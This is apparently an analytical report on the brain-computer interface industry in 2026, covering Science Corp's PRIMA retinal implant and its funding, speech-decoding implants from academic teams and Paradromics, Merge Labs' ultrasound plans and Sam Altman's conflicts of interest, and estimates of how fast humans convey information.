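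The purchase saved Science years of work. Science had a product on the market five years after its founding, while Neuralink was only starting its pivotal trial ten years after its own. Because Science bought PRIMA, the implant's results are weak evidence of how well the company can develop a device from scratch. Science now makes the chip itself and is designing a higher-resolution version that covers more of the retina.

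In March 2026 Science raised $230 million in a Series C round to bring PRIMA to market and move its other projects into human trials. Existing investors Khosla Ventures, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Y Combinator, IQT and Quiet Capital took part, according to Science Corporation's *Science Closes $230 Million Series C to Fund Commercialization of PRIMA*. Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026) put the valuation at $1.5 billion including the new money, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. That made Science the second most valuable brain implant company, after Neuralink.

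PRIMA received its CE mark in July 2026, 13 months after Science applied. The mark allows sales in 30 European countries, and Science started in Germany. By mid-November, surgeons there were implanting the commercial version and had dozens more operations scheduled, according to BigGo Finance's *Science Corp Raises $400 Million at $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026), a summary that draws on TechCrunch and Bloomberg. Italy, France and the UK were to follow. Science planned to offer PRIMA to self-paying patients at Moorfields' private hospital in London, but would not disclose the price.

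Dozens of operations will bring in little money for a company of this size. Selling many more implants will probably depend on public health systems and insurers, and Science has to apply for reimbursement country by country.

On 17 November 2026 Science announced a $400 million Series D. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) noted that the company named no lead investor and disclosed no valuation. The reported valuation of $3.5 billion comes from one unnamed person who spoke to TechCrunch. Khosla Ventures and Y Combinator invested again, joined by the hospital company Tenet Healthcare and the Ackman Oxman Institute, which had helped lead Precision's round two months earlier.

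If the $3.5 billion includes the new money, as BigGo Finance assumes, investors valued Science at $3.1 billion before the round, about twice its valuation eight months earlier. In between, the company had won its CE mark, started selling PRIMA and presented three-year data. These steps reduced the risk that PRIMA would never reach patients, so a higher valuation was reasonable, though they didn't show how many people would buy the implant.

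### Is the disease rare?

In the United States, Science wants to sell PRIMA under a Humanitarian Device Exemption, which requires it to show only probable benefit. By law, this route is only for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people in the country each year. AMD seems an unlikely candidate because it is the most common cause of incurable blindness in older people.

Science argues that advanced AMD in both eyes is uncommon, even though AMD as a whole is not. Dina wrote, citing TechCrunch, that Science persuaded the FDA of this. The agency has given PRIMA a Humanitarian Use Device designation, a step towards the exemption that does not itself permit sales. Science has since applied to sell the device, and Hodak told Bloomberg that he expected it to be available in the first half of 2027.

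There is a reasonable medical case for the narrower group, since people with one good eye can still read and so have less to gain from a chip and more reason to avoid the surgery. The route also suits Science's evidence. A trial of 38 people without a control group may be enough to show probable benefit, but the FDA could ask for more before accepting that a device for a common disease is effective.

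The disadvantage is a smaller market. In its publicity, Science often cites the 5 million people with geographic atrophy worldwide, and its reported valuation works out at $700 for each of them. But the company says this version of PRIMA is only for those with severe vision loss. To treat a much larger group in the US, Science would probably need ordinary premarket approval and a larger trial.

PRIMA could reach more patients if it works in other diseases, and Science is testing it in people with Stargardt disease, an inherited condition that also destroys central vision. Eyesmart's *Industry News* describes planned trials at Sydney Eye Hospital in Stargardt disease and retinitis pigmentosa, another inherited cause of blindness. The same article reports that Science wants to become the first profitable BCI company.

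### Does a chip in the eye count as a brain-computer interface?

Science calls PRIMA a BCI, and there are arguments for doing so. The retina develops from the same tissue as the brain and is part of the central nervous system. PRIMA sends information from a computer to living nerve cells, and many definitions of a BCI include devices that only send signals in this direction. The 2026 review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* lists PRIMA among such devices but notes that PRIMA does not adjust its stimulation in response to neural signals.

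China's regulator takes the narrower view. Its June 2026 definition excludes PRIMA because the implant does not read neural signals. The broad definition would also count cochlear implants as BCIs, which would mean that the industry has been selling its products for decades.

The narrower definition is more useful to prospective investors because the two kinds of device face different problems. Neuralink's decoder has to keep up with changing signals, whereas PRIMA always sends a camera picture to the same grid of pixels, and the patient has to do most of the learning. Investors can therefore learn a good deal from PRIMA's success about whether regulators will accept a new neural implant, but very little about whether Neuralink's or Synchron's devices will work well enough to sell.

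The choice of definition also affects the industry's claims to be first. Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA* describes PRIMA as the first BCI with a CE mark for restoring "form vision", meaning the ability to read letters, numbers and words. The claim depends on that qualifier because Argus II, an earlier retinal implant, reached the market long before PRIMA, although the best vision researchers reported with it was much blurrier.

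Science accounts for $630 million of the $1.82 billion that PL Neuro counts for the largest companies in 2026. Funding rose 75% from 2025 with Science included, but only about 14% without it. The 14% figure somewhat understates growth at the other companies because Neuralink raised an unusually large round in 2025. If Neuralink is also excluded, funding for the remaining companies roughly tripled, from $390 million to $1.19 billion. Investment surged even without Science, but the surge was much smaller in dollars.

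At least 43 people received PRIMA across its main trial and an earlier study of five patients. Adding them to the roughly 100 people with long-term implants in or on the cortex would raise that count by more than 40%, not including any commercial patients or people with older retinal implants.

### Living neurons as the connection

Science has a second project that would be a brain interface by almost any definition. Its biohybrid device combines silicon electronics with lab-grown neurons. The device is meant to sit against the brain, where the added neurons would grow connections to the patient's own and carry signals between the brain and the electronics.

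The approach is attractive because neurons, unlike metal electrodes, can grow fine branches and form synapses, the junctions through which brain cells normally communicate. In principle, a device carrying many neurons could reach a large number of brain cells without a needle or thread for each one.

Living cells also bring problems the other companies do not have. The implanted cells need to survive, avoid attack by the immune system and connect to useful cells instead of random ones. Even if they connect well, Science will need to learn what their signals mean. The device could also be hard to remove, since the connections would be part of the patient's brain.

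Science has tested the biohybrid device only in animals. It is designing the first human trials with Murat Günel, a professor of neurosurgery at Yale, who has said the approach could eventually help treat Parkinson's disease and other brain disorders. The company has chosen the first disease it wants to treat but has not named it. In November 2026 it hoped to begin human trials by about March 2028.

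Part of the $400 million will pay for this work, though Science has not said how much. Investors are therefore buying a stake in both PRIMA, which has trial results and its first sales, and the biohybrid device, which could be useful for many more conditions but has not yet been tried in a person.

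## Paradromics and the restoration of speech

Science has not yet tested its biohybrid device in a person, but other implants have been turning attempted speech into words since 2021. T15 speaks using the same four arrays that he uses to steer a cursor. He has averaged 56 words a minute with the BCI, compared with 6.3 when he types using a mouse that follows his head movements. Machine learning has improved speech decoding more than cursor control, because a speech decoder has to distinguish dozens of sounds and assemble them into words. Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, chose speech for its first long-term trial.

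### From attempted speech to a synthetic voice

The electrodes sit in the part of the motor cortex that moves the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) recorded from participant T12, a woman with ALS. Years after she lost intelligible speech, her brain activity still reflected how healthy speakers form each consonant and vowel. Signals for all the speech muscles were mixed within arrays only 3.2 millimetres across, so a decoder can work from a small patch of cortex. Two more arrays in Broca's area, which scientists have traditionally linked to producing speech, picked up almost nothing useful.

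Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the same kinds of signal features as the cursor decoder to estimate which sound the person is trying to make. It gives a probability for each of the 39 phonemes (the basic sounds of English), for silence, and for a "blank" that marks no new sound.

This network is hard to train because researchers know which sentence they asked for but not when the person attempted each sound. They use a method from speech recognition called connectionist temporal classification, which doesn't require anyone to mark where each sound begins. The three sounds of "cat", for example, could fall across the time steps in many ways, with some sounds lasting longer or starting later. The method adds up the probabilities of all the timings that give the right sounds in the right order, and adjusts the network to raise that total.

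A language model then turns the sounds into words. It has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which, and the software looks for the sentence that best fits both the sounds and plausible English. A text-to-speech program can then read the sentence aloud. T15's program imitates his voice from before his illness.

While T15 is talking, his latest system, described by Card and colleagues, adds a decoding delay of about a quarter of a second or less. Finalizing a sentence takes a median of 1.8 seconds more, nearly all of it spent running language models.

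### How a language model corrects a sound, or changes a word

Suppose a user tries to say "I need to take my pills". The mouth forms P and B in much the same way, and Willett and colleagues found that their decoder was more likely to confuse sounds of that kind. With invented numbers, the choice between two words might look like this:

| Word | Match to the sounds | Probability after "I need to take my" | Product |
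|---|---|---|---|
| bills | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| pills | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The brain signals slightly favour "bills", but "pills" wins by about 13 to 1 because people say it far more often in that position.

The same arithmetic works against a user who meant "bills". The software would choose "bills" only if it matched the sounds more than 20 times as well as "pills" did. Later words can help, since "to the post office" makes "bills" more plausible, and T15's system reconsiders the whole sentence once he has finished. But names, jokes and unexpected remarks are always at a disadvantage.

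These errors are also hard for a listener to notice, because a language model produces real words in a sensible order rather than misspellings. T15 rated one decoded sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as mostly correct, so some of the words were wrong, but a stranger could not tell which. T15 can fix such mistakes by looking at buttons on a screen. Someone who has lost control of their eyes might not be able to, which would be a serious problem if they were consenting to medical treatment.

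Researchers accept this risk because decoders depend heavily on the language model. T12's network misidentified about a fifth of the sounds in every test, but the error rate for the final words was 9.1% with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Willett and colleagues later cut the higher rate to 17.4% by applying a better language model to the same recordings.

*Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) notes that much of the progress on a shared test for brain-to-text decoders has come from language modelling, not from extracting more information from the brain signals. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026) decoded speech without an external language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. If such errors were spread evenly, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be correct.

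### Fast progress in very few people

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person was asked to say. The 2021 figures below come from *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field. T12's results are from Willett and colleagues. *Brain Implants That Help Paralyzed People Speak Just Broke New Records*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the university's trial with Ann, who had a stroke. T15's first results appeared in Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*.

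| Year | Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Person with a brainstem stroke | On the surface | 50 | 15.2 | 25.6% |
| 2023 | T12 | 128 in speech motor cortex | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | Ann | 253 on the surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| 2024 | T15 | 256 in speech motor cortex | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | T15, using his voice | The same | 125,000 | 30.6 | under 1% |
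| 2026 | T15, mouthing silently | The same | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |

The six rows describe four people. Most of the other trials in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* also had one participant each, so nobody yet knows what a typical patient could expect.

The most important step came between 2023 and 2024, when the error rate fell from about 25%, which makes ordinary conversation difficult, to 2.5%, which is better than the roughly 5% of dictation software. T15 also needed far less preparation than T12, who had spent well over two hours a day recording sentences and waiting for the network to train. On his first day, T15 reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of training data. The researchers left his first attempt out of the results because he cried with joy when the right words appeared, and they stopped to let his family celebrate.

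T15 had twice as many electrodes in the useful area as T12, but that probably explains only part of the improvement. In T12's data, doubling the number of electrodes cut the error rate by about 43%. The same cut would lower her 17.4% error rate with the better language model to about 10%, four times T15's rate. T15 also spoke at half T12's speed, and his brain signals may have been clearer than hers.

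The 2026 study's 99.2% accuracy comes from sentences that researchers asked T15 to repeat, while its speed of 56 words a minute comes from his own conversations. In those conversations, he came to prefer mouthing words silently because it was less tiring.

Accuracy was lower in his conversations. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% as completely correct straight away. He corrected another 12.9% himself and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The study's figure of 92% "at least mostly correct" is the sum of these three percentages.

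T15's sentences averaged just under 11 words, so at 99.2% word accuracy, about 92% of them would contain no errors. If 53.3% of sentences are error-free and mistakes are spread evenly, about 94% of words are right. Some of the gap comes from silent speech, and some from an older decoder he used for most of the study. He was also strict, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error. Even so, he chose the BCI over his other ways of communicating and used it to keep a full-time job. That is stronger evidence of its value than any score on prompted sentences.

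### A voice without a vocabulary

Text loses tone and emphasis, and a pause after every sentence makes it hard to interrupt or join in a conversation. Two studies in 2025 tested ways to produce sound while the person was still speaking.

The first was with Ann. Her earlier system took about eight seconds to voice a sentence, while the new one produced its first sound within a second after she began trying to speak, according to Ellery's University of California article on the study. Ann could make no sounds for the decoder to learn from, so the researchers used a text-to-speech program to generate the audio she would have produced. They then tested 26 words outside the training vocabulary, such as "Bravo", and reported that the system handled them well. Her median speed was 47.5 words a minute, according to The Irish Times' *great progress in the race to turn brainwaves into fluent speech*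 (2025), compared with 78 for her earlier text decoder.

The second, *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025), describes a decoder that predicts the sound of T15's voice every 10 milliseconds, without first decoding phonemes or words. With it, he could say "hmm", pronounce made-up words, turn a statement into a question and hum simple melodies in three pitches. Christian Herff, a neuroscientist who was not involved, called it "the holy grail in speech BCIs" in Scientific American's *Brain Implant Lets Man with ALS Speak and Sing*.

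This approach has no language model, so it cannot replace an intended word with a more common one, but it also cannot correct unclear speech. *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* reports that listeners who wrote down what they heard got 43.75% of the words wrong. T15's error rate with the same arrays had been 2.5% when a language model helped choose the words. For now, users have to choose between expressive speech and speech that others can reliably understand.

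### Decoding words a person only thinks

All these systems require the user to try to speak, which can be exhausting for someone with weak breathing and facial muscles. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether imagining the words was enough. Their four participants included T12 and T15.

Imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted words, but weaker. In real-time tests with a 50-word vocabulary, three participants had word error rates of 14%, 24% and 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, the two people tested had error rates between 26% and 54%. These rates are too high for daily use, though all three participants preferred imagining words to attempting them because it took less effort.

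The same finding raises a privacy problem, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could also pick up some imagined speech, and a BCI might then voice something its user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues therefore tested whether they could decode inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. They had two participants count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them how to count. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the counting went on. When the researchers asked participants to think about something such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The experiments show that a decoder can pick up fragments of verbal thought, but this is far from reading a person's mind.

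In one of the two safeguards the researchers tested, they trained the decoder on examples of inner speech labelled as silence. On recorded data, the only kind tested, this effectively blocked inner speech without decoding attempted speech less accurately. It works partly because brain signals differ when a person intends to move, even in a man who could move only his eyes.

The second safeguard, for people who want to use inner speech, is a keyword the user thinks to unlock the decoder. It worked 98.75% of the time with T12, which is consistent with 79 successes in 80 attempts. T15 produced about 410 sentences per day of use. If he had to unlock his system for every sentence, T12's success rate would mean about five failures a day, so unlocking it once per conversation would be more practical.

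### Paradromics' first participant

Paradromics' implant, Connexus, also records from individual neurons inside the cortex. It is fully implanted and sends its data wirelessly through the skin. T15's system has two connectors fixed to his skull and a cart of computers that keeps him from using it outside his home. Sergey Stavisky, who co-leads the research with T15 at the University of California, Davis, said in 2025 that Paradromics had a system with 1,600 electrodes, more than six times as many as T15 has.

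Stavisky thought that a thousand or more electrodes would make direct voice synthesis "just work". The case for more electrodes is weaker for text, because the 2024 study with T15 concluded that about 200 in the right areas were enough for very high accuracy. Extra electrodes may therefore help most with fast silent speech, inner speech and synthesised voices, where errors are still common.

In November 2025, the FDA allowed Paradromics to begin an early feasibility study, Connect-One. Surgeons at University of Michigan Health implanted the first long-term device in June 2026, in a woman in her 60s with a progressive motor neuron disease. Her husband can often understand her limited speech, but other people struggle to.

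In September 2026 Paradromics announced that she was using the implant to speak in her own words. Her first free sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say", and the decoder got all of it right. She also talked to her grandchildren on the phone, with the system voicing her side of the call. The company reported that it could find distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech.

This is a real achievement only three months after surgery, particularly with a wireless implant. But the announcement didn't include speed, vocabulary size or error rate, and a company can choose which sentences to quote. That matters because T15's decoder was almost perfect on prompted sentences but made mistakes in nearly half of his own.

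In October the FDA dropped a rule that participants must live within four hours' drive of one of the three trial hospitals. That should speed up recruitment, but Paradromics still described only one person with the implant. That month the company reported four years of stable recordings, which must have come from animals because its first long-term human implant was only four months old.

Paradromics' *Platform* page advertises more than 200 bits per second, "20x faster than any other BCI technology", which is more than anyone could convey by talking. If each word were chosen from 125,000 equally likely ones, it would convey about 17 bits, and normal conversation at 160 words a minute would convey about 45 bits per second. Real speech is more predictable, so it conveys less. The figure is better read as a measure of how much data the hardware can carry than of how quickly a patient can communicate.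 In November 2026, Paradromics announced a collaboration with Nvidia that aims to cut the decoding delay to under 10 milliseconds, about the same delay that the voice-synthesis study with T15 had already achieved using a rack of computers.

Investors have given Paradromics far less than they have given its rivals. Even the $180 million it reports, which includes federal money, is about a seventh of PL Neuro's figure for Neuralink. Paradromics had no round of $50 million or more in 2025 or 2026, so it largely missed the surge, although restoring speech is among the best-supported uses of a BCI. One possible reason is that Neuralink is also testing speech, with an implant that already has dozens of users.

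### Blackrock Neurotech and Echo Neurotech

Blackrock Neurotech, of Salt Lake City, made the arrays for all four participants in the inner-speech study. Much of the best evidence for speech BCIs therefore comes from Blackrock's hardware, though not from its research. According to the 2024 study with T15, the company took no part in collecting or reporting the data. Blackrock's long record with the Utah array is an advantage, but the version used in these trials is a poor consumer product because its connectors pass through the skin.

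Tether, which issues the largest digital currency pegged to the US dollar, bought a majority stake in Blackrock for $200 million in April 2024. PL Neuro's $223 million total for that year includes Precision's $102 million round, so it cannot include all of Tether's money. If the whole sum went into Blackrock, the 2024 total could be as high as $423 million, about the same as in 2023, and the apparent dip before the surge would disappear.

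Edward Chang, whose UCSF laboratory ran the trials with Ann, co-founded Echo Neurotech, which raised about $50 million in January 2025. Those trials give the company a strong scientific starting point, but it has far less of a public record than Paradromics.

### Who produced the advance

Universities produced nearly all the published gains in speed and accuracy, largely with public and charitable money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the Davis team, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. The streaming study with Ann had support from an NIH institute, the National Science Foundation, a Japanese government programme and private donors. Several researchers who worked with T12 belonged to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity.

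Companies contributed too, mostly in less visible ways. Blackrock supplied reliable arrays, and the decoders use methods that the technology industry helped develop for speech recognition. The language models in the 2024 study were openly available, so the researchers did not have to build their own.

Paradromics has built directly on the academic work. Its lead investigator, David Brandman, runs the Davis research with Stavisky, and Daniel Rubin, who leads the Boston site, co-wrote the inner-speech study. The company adds an implant that a patient could use at home without a cart of computers or a connector in the skull. Universities have rarely had the money or manufacturing capacity to build such a device and take it through a pivotal trial.

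The published methods help every company, including Neuralink, so a good decoder alone is unlikely to keep competitors away. Investors in Paradromics are paying mainly for its hardware, its patient recordings and its chance of getting through the trials. Cuts to public research funds could also hurt the company, since it may again need university laboratories for the next improvement in decoding.

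## Merge Labs: OpenAI's investment and the case for joining people to AI

Merge Labs raised more in its first funding round than Paradromics has raised in total. As of May 2026, however, Merge had published no data from people, according to BCI Intel's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*. The company plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes, and its stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, which goes well beyond treating paralysis.

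### The seed round

Merge Labs emerged from secrecy on 15 January 2026 with a seed round of $252 million, the figure in Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). TechCrunch's *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* reports that a source confirmed the valuation was $850 million and that OpenAI had made the largest investment. The exact size of OpenAI's investment is unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. Other investors included Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who co-founded the video game company Valve.

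Merge Labs grew out of a project at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that built an ultrasound device for imaging the brain, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Merge Labs has six co-founders. Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman are researchers, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig are technology entrepreneurs, and Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.

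Investors valued Precision at about $780 million before its September round, when it had a 30-day clearance and had tested its film in almost 100 patients. They gave Merge Labs a similar valuation before its own round, although it had no human data: $850 million, or about $600 million if the reported figure includes the new cash.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives two reasons for the investment. OpenAI expects BCIs to become a natural way for anyone to use AI, because computing has become more useful each time people gained a more direct way to express what they want. It also thinks AI can help build the device by speeding up the research and interpreting a user's intent from limited, noisy signals. The two companies plan to collaborate on scientific foundation models, which are large AI models trained on research data.

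The second reason is easier to support because language models have already helped speech implants so much. But an ultrasound device would start from a weaker signal, which raises the risk that the model changes what the user meant.

### Altman on both sides of the deal

Altman runs OpenAI, which made the largest investment in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that he would not invest his own money in Merge Labs. He may still own part of it, because founders usually receive shares for starting a company. At a valuation of $850 million, a 1% stake would be worth $8.5 million on paper.

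OpenAI's announcement comes closest to addressing the conflict of interest when it describes Sam Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". OpenAI did not disclose there how large his stake is, who negotiated the price or whether he took part in the decision to invest. Bain Capital and Gabe Newell also bought shares, which is some evidence that the price was reasonable, though the evidence would be stronger if one of them had been the largest investor.

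TechCrunch called the deal circular and described it as part of a pattern. *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain computer interfaces* summarises TechCrunch's reporting that the OpenAI Startup Fund has backed other companies connected to Altman, including Rain AI and Red Queen Bio. According to the same summary, OpenAI has also made commercial agreements with the energy companies Helion and Oklo, which Altman owned a stake in or chaired.

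The House Oversight Committee (2026) is investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they have an interest. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman on 8 May. The letter's main example was Helion, in which Altman had invested $375 million. According to press reports Comer cited, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times Helion's previous value.

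Comer did not mention Merge Labs, but his questions apply to it. He asked OpenAI for a briefing by 22 May on the audit committee that its board set up to review such conflicts of interest, and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed details about it. He also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. If so, Brockman is not an entirely independent check on Altman.

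### Reading the brain from its blood flow

When neurons fire, they use energy, and nearby vessels deliver more blood. Ultrasound can detect this increase in blood, but not the neurons' voltage spikes. A probe sends pulses of sound into the brain, and some of the sound bounces off red blood cells. Because the blood moves between pulses and most of the surrounding tissue does not, a computer can separate the two kinds of echo and map how much blood is in each place. A decoder then learns which maps go with which intentions, much as T15's decoder learned from voltage spikes.

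Zhang (2026) reviewed this method and put its resolution at about 0.1 millimetres. A cube of human cortex that size holds a few dozen neurons, so the method does not show single cells, but it gives a much finer picture than EEG. It can also cover much more of the brain than an electrode array.

The main drawback is delay. The equipment can produce an image every 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, but blood flow takes one to two seconds to respond, so successive images contain largely the same information. A user who had to wait a second or more to see each correction would keep steering past the target. Neuralink's delay, by comparison, is about 22 milliseconds.

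A slow signal can still carry a lot of information if each reading distinguishes many intentions. With one reading every two seconds, a decoder would need to distinguish about 56 equally likely intentions, almost without error, to match T15's 2.90 bits per second. To reach 10 bits per second, it would need to distinguish about a million. Choosing from a menu therefore looks feasible, but fast typing looks very hard unless Merge Labs finds a faster signal than blood flow.

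### What the skull does to the sound

The figure of 0.1 millimetres depends on the sound reaching the brain in good condition. Bone absorbs, scatters and bends ultrasound, and it blocks high frequencies the most. Higher frequencies have shorter wavelengths, and ordinary ultrasound cannot separate two objects much closer together than one wavelength.

Sound travels through soft tissue at roughly 1,540 metres a second, so its wavelength is about 0.1 millimetres at 15 megahertz. At 1.5 megahertz, sound passes through bone much better, but its wavelength is about 1 millimetre. Each point in the ultrasound image then covers a thousand times the volume and tens of thousands of neurons, though the image is still sharper than EEG.

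Researchers have obtained their best results where part of the skull was missing, as the ultrasound start-up Aleph acknowledges in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). Merge Labs promises to "avoid implants into brain tissue", which would still permit a device in the skull or beneath it. Such a device would get a much better signal than a headset, but it would need surgery, and far fewer healthy people would want it.

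### Making neurons visible to ultrasound

Merge Labs also wants to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". BCI Intel describes the plan as ultrasound imaging combined with engineered proteins that report on neural activity.

Shapiro's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology has worked for years on one candidate, the gas vesicle, a gas-filled protein shell that some aquatic microbes make to float. Gas is far less dense than water, so the shells reflect ultrasound strongly. If scientists delivered the right genes to neurons, the neurons could make the shells themselves and would stand out in an ultrasound image.

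A shell can reveal when a neuron fires only if its echo changes with the cell's activity, for instance when calcium flows in during firing. A sensor of this kind could in principle avoid the wait for blood flow, and it could also strengthen the signal enough to make up for some of what is lost through the skull.

Engineered cells could also carry information into the brain. *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (Rice, 2025) describes how researchers use gene delivery to make cells respond to focused ultrasound. A commercial product would need precise genetic targeting, safe and lasting delivery, and ultrasound equipment that works outside the laboratory that invented it. Merge Labs intends to both read and modulate the brain, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs*.

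"Less invasive" is therefore debatable. The approach would avoid putting needles in the brain, but it would genetically alter neurons, and surgeons cannot remove a gene the way Precision's surgeons can remove its film. The FDA regulates gene therapies as biological products, so the company would probably have to prove the safety of a treatment as well as a device. Regulators would presumably also consider that a healthy person who wants to talk to a chatbot without typing has much less reason to accept an uncertain risk than a person with ALS, who might accept it to speak again.

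Zhang adds that the safety of long-term ultrasound exposure is still unclear, and that systems that both read and influence the brain are still proofs of concept. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, citing *Nature*, reported that the technology would take decades to develop. Such estimates are rough. AI may shorten the laboratory work, but it can do less to shorten the years that doctors need to follow patients after a gene therapy.

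### Bridge Neurotech and Aleph

Two smaller companies are trying to read blood flow without altering any genes. Will Biederman founded one of them, Bridge Neurotech, in 2026 after leading work on a miniature brain-imaging device at Forest Neurotech, where Merge Labs also originated. As a doctoral student, he developed the chip that Neuralink used for its first implants. Bridge plans a wearable device and will license ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network.

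Constantin reported that by October 2026 Bridge was recruiting for its first human study in Redwood City, California. The study is open to healthy adults and to people with a synthetic plate replacing part of their skull. If the plates let ultrasound through more easily than bone, comparing the two groups could give a direct measure of how much the skull impedes the ultrasound.

In June 2026, Aleph released what it believes is the most detailed ultrasound image of blood vessels in a living human brain taken through an intact skull. The company infused tiny gas bubbles, an approved contrast agent, into a person's blood over four minutes. Each bubble appears as a blur about one wavelength wide, but software can estimate the centre of the blur much more precisely. Combining millions of these positions shows the vessels in finer detail than the wavelength would normally allow.

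The image is impressive, and Aleph has released the data and the software. But it shows the brain's blood vessels rather than its activity. The method also depends on infused bubbles, and people won't want an infusion each time they use a computer. Without bubbles, Aleph has to rely on red blood cells, which return much weaker echoes. The company thinks machine learning can recover the missing signal, because ordinary processing discards about 99.9% of the data that a probe receives, but it has yet to demonstrate this.

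Aleph favors ultrasound because, it argues, thoughts are spread across the brain, while 1,000 electrodes reach at most 0.001% of it. That limit would matter for a general link to a person's thinking, but evidently not for cursor control or speech, which researchers have decoded from small patches of the brain. In China, Gestala is also working on ultrasound, starting with stimulation.

### Two arguments for a merger

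Most paralysed people who want a BCI soon would do better with an implant that already works. The case for paying $850 million for Merge Labs therefore depends heavily on healthy users. Bloomberg reported that investors across Silicon Valley expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains.

The name Merge Labs refers to the idea that people and machines will merge, which R&D World traces to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He has predicted that this will happen by 2045. Altman wrote about the idea in a 2017 essay called *The Merge*, which shares its title with Vance's later profile of Noland Arbaugh.

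Altman argued that superhuman AI is going to happen unless people destroy themselves first. He expected two species that both want to dominate the planet to come into conflict, and thought they would be safer as one team whose members care about each other. He concluded that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described was for humanity to serve as a "biological bootloader", a small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed.

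Altman wrote that a merger could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, so his argument does not require an implant. He thought the merger had already begun with phones and social media. His public emphasis has since changed. In July 2026 The Nation (2026) contrasted the essay with a newer statement in which he promised tools to "augment and elevate people" instead of entities to replace them. His stated wishes for a BCI are fairly modest. In August 2025 he told reporters that he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that he might want a device that only reads.

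In 2018 Musk described Neuralink's long-term purpose as a high-bandwidth link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI, because "we have a bandwidth problem" and fingers are too slow. His view can be tested more directly than Altman's, since it implies that people have much more to express than their hands and mouths can transmit.

### How fast people think

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected nearly a century of measurements and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They estimate how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task.

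An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder adds no information, because the text stays the same.

The table gives more of their figures and adds two implants. The rate for T15 is calculated the same way, from his 56 words a minute.

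| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| T15 speaking through his implant | about 4.7 |
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Best results in laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Neuralink's record, by its own scoring | 11.3 |
| Listening to English at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
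| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |

The figures in the table vary more than the headline figure of 10 suggests, and "between 5 and 50" would describe them better. The two for spoken language differ threefold, largely because researchers made different assumptions about how predictable speech is. This variation hardly matters for Musk's argument, since a home internet connection carries millions of bits per second.

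Low output could reflect slow hands rather than slow thinking, so Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. In one record attempt of 12.78 seconds, the solver studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at almost 12 bits per second. He then needed about as long to carry out the solution. If his fingers had been the limit, carrying out the solution should have taken much longer than studying the cube.

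Neuralink's results are consistent with this. Bypassing the hand greatly helps people who cannot use their hands, but even the company's record score is only slightly higher than its engineers' scores with an ordinary mouse. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk himself would gain little from an implant, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

### Is there a faster stream underneath?

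These measurements all record what people do with an ordinary body, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of thought that the body never expresses. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the question is open but doubts that such a stream would be orders of magnitude faster.

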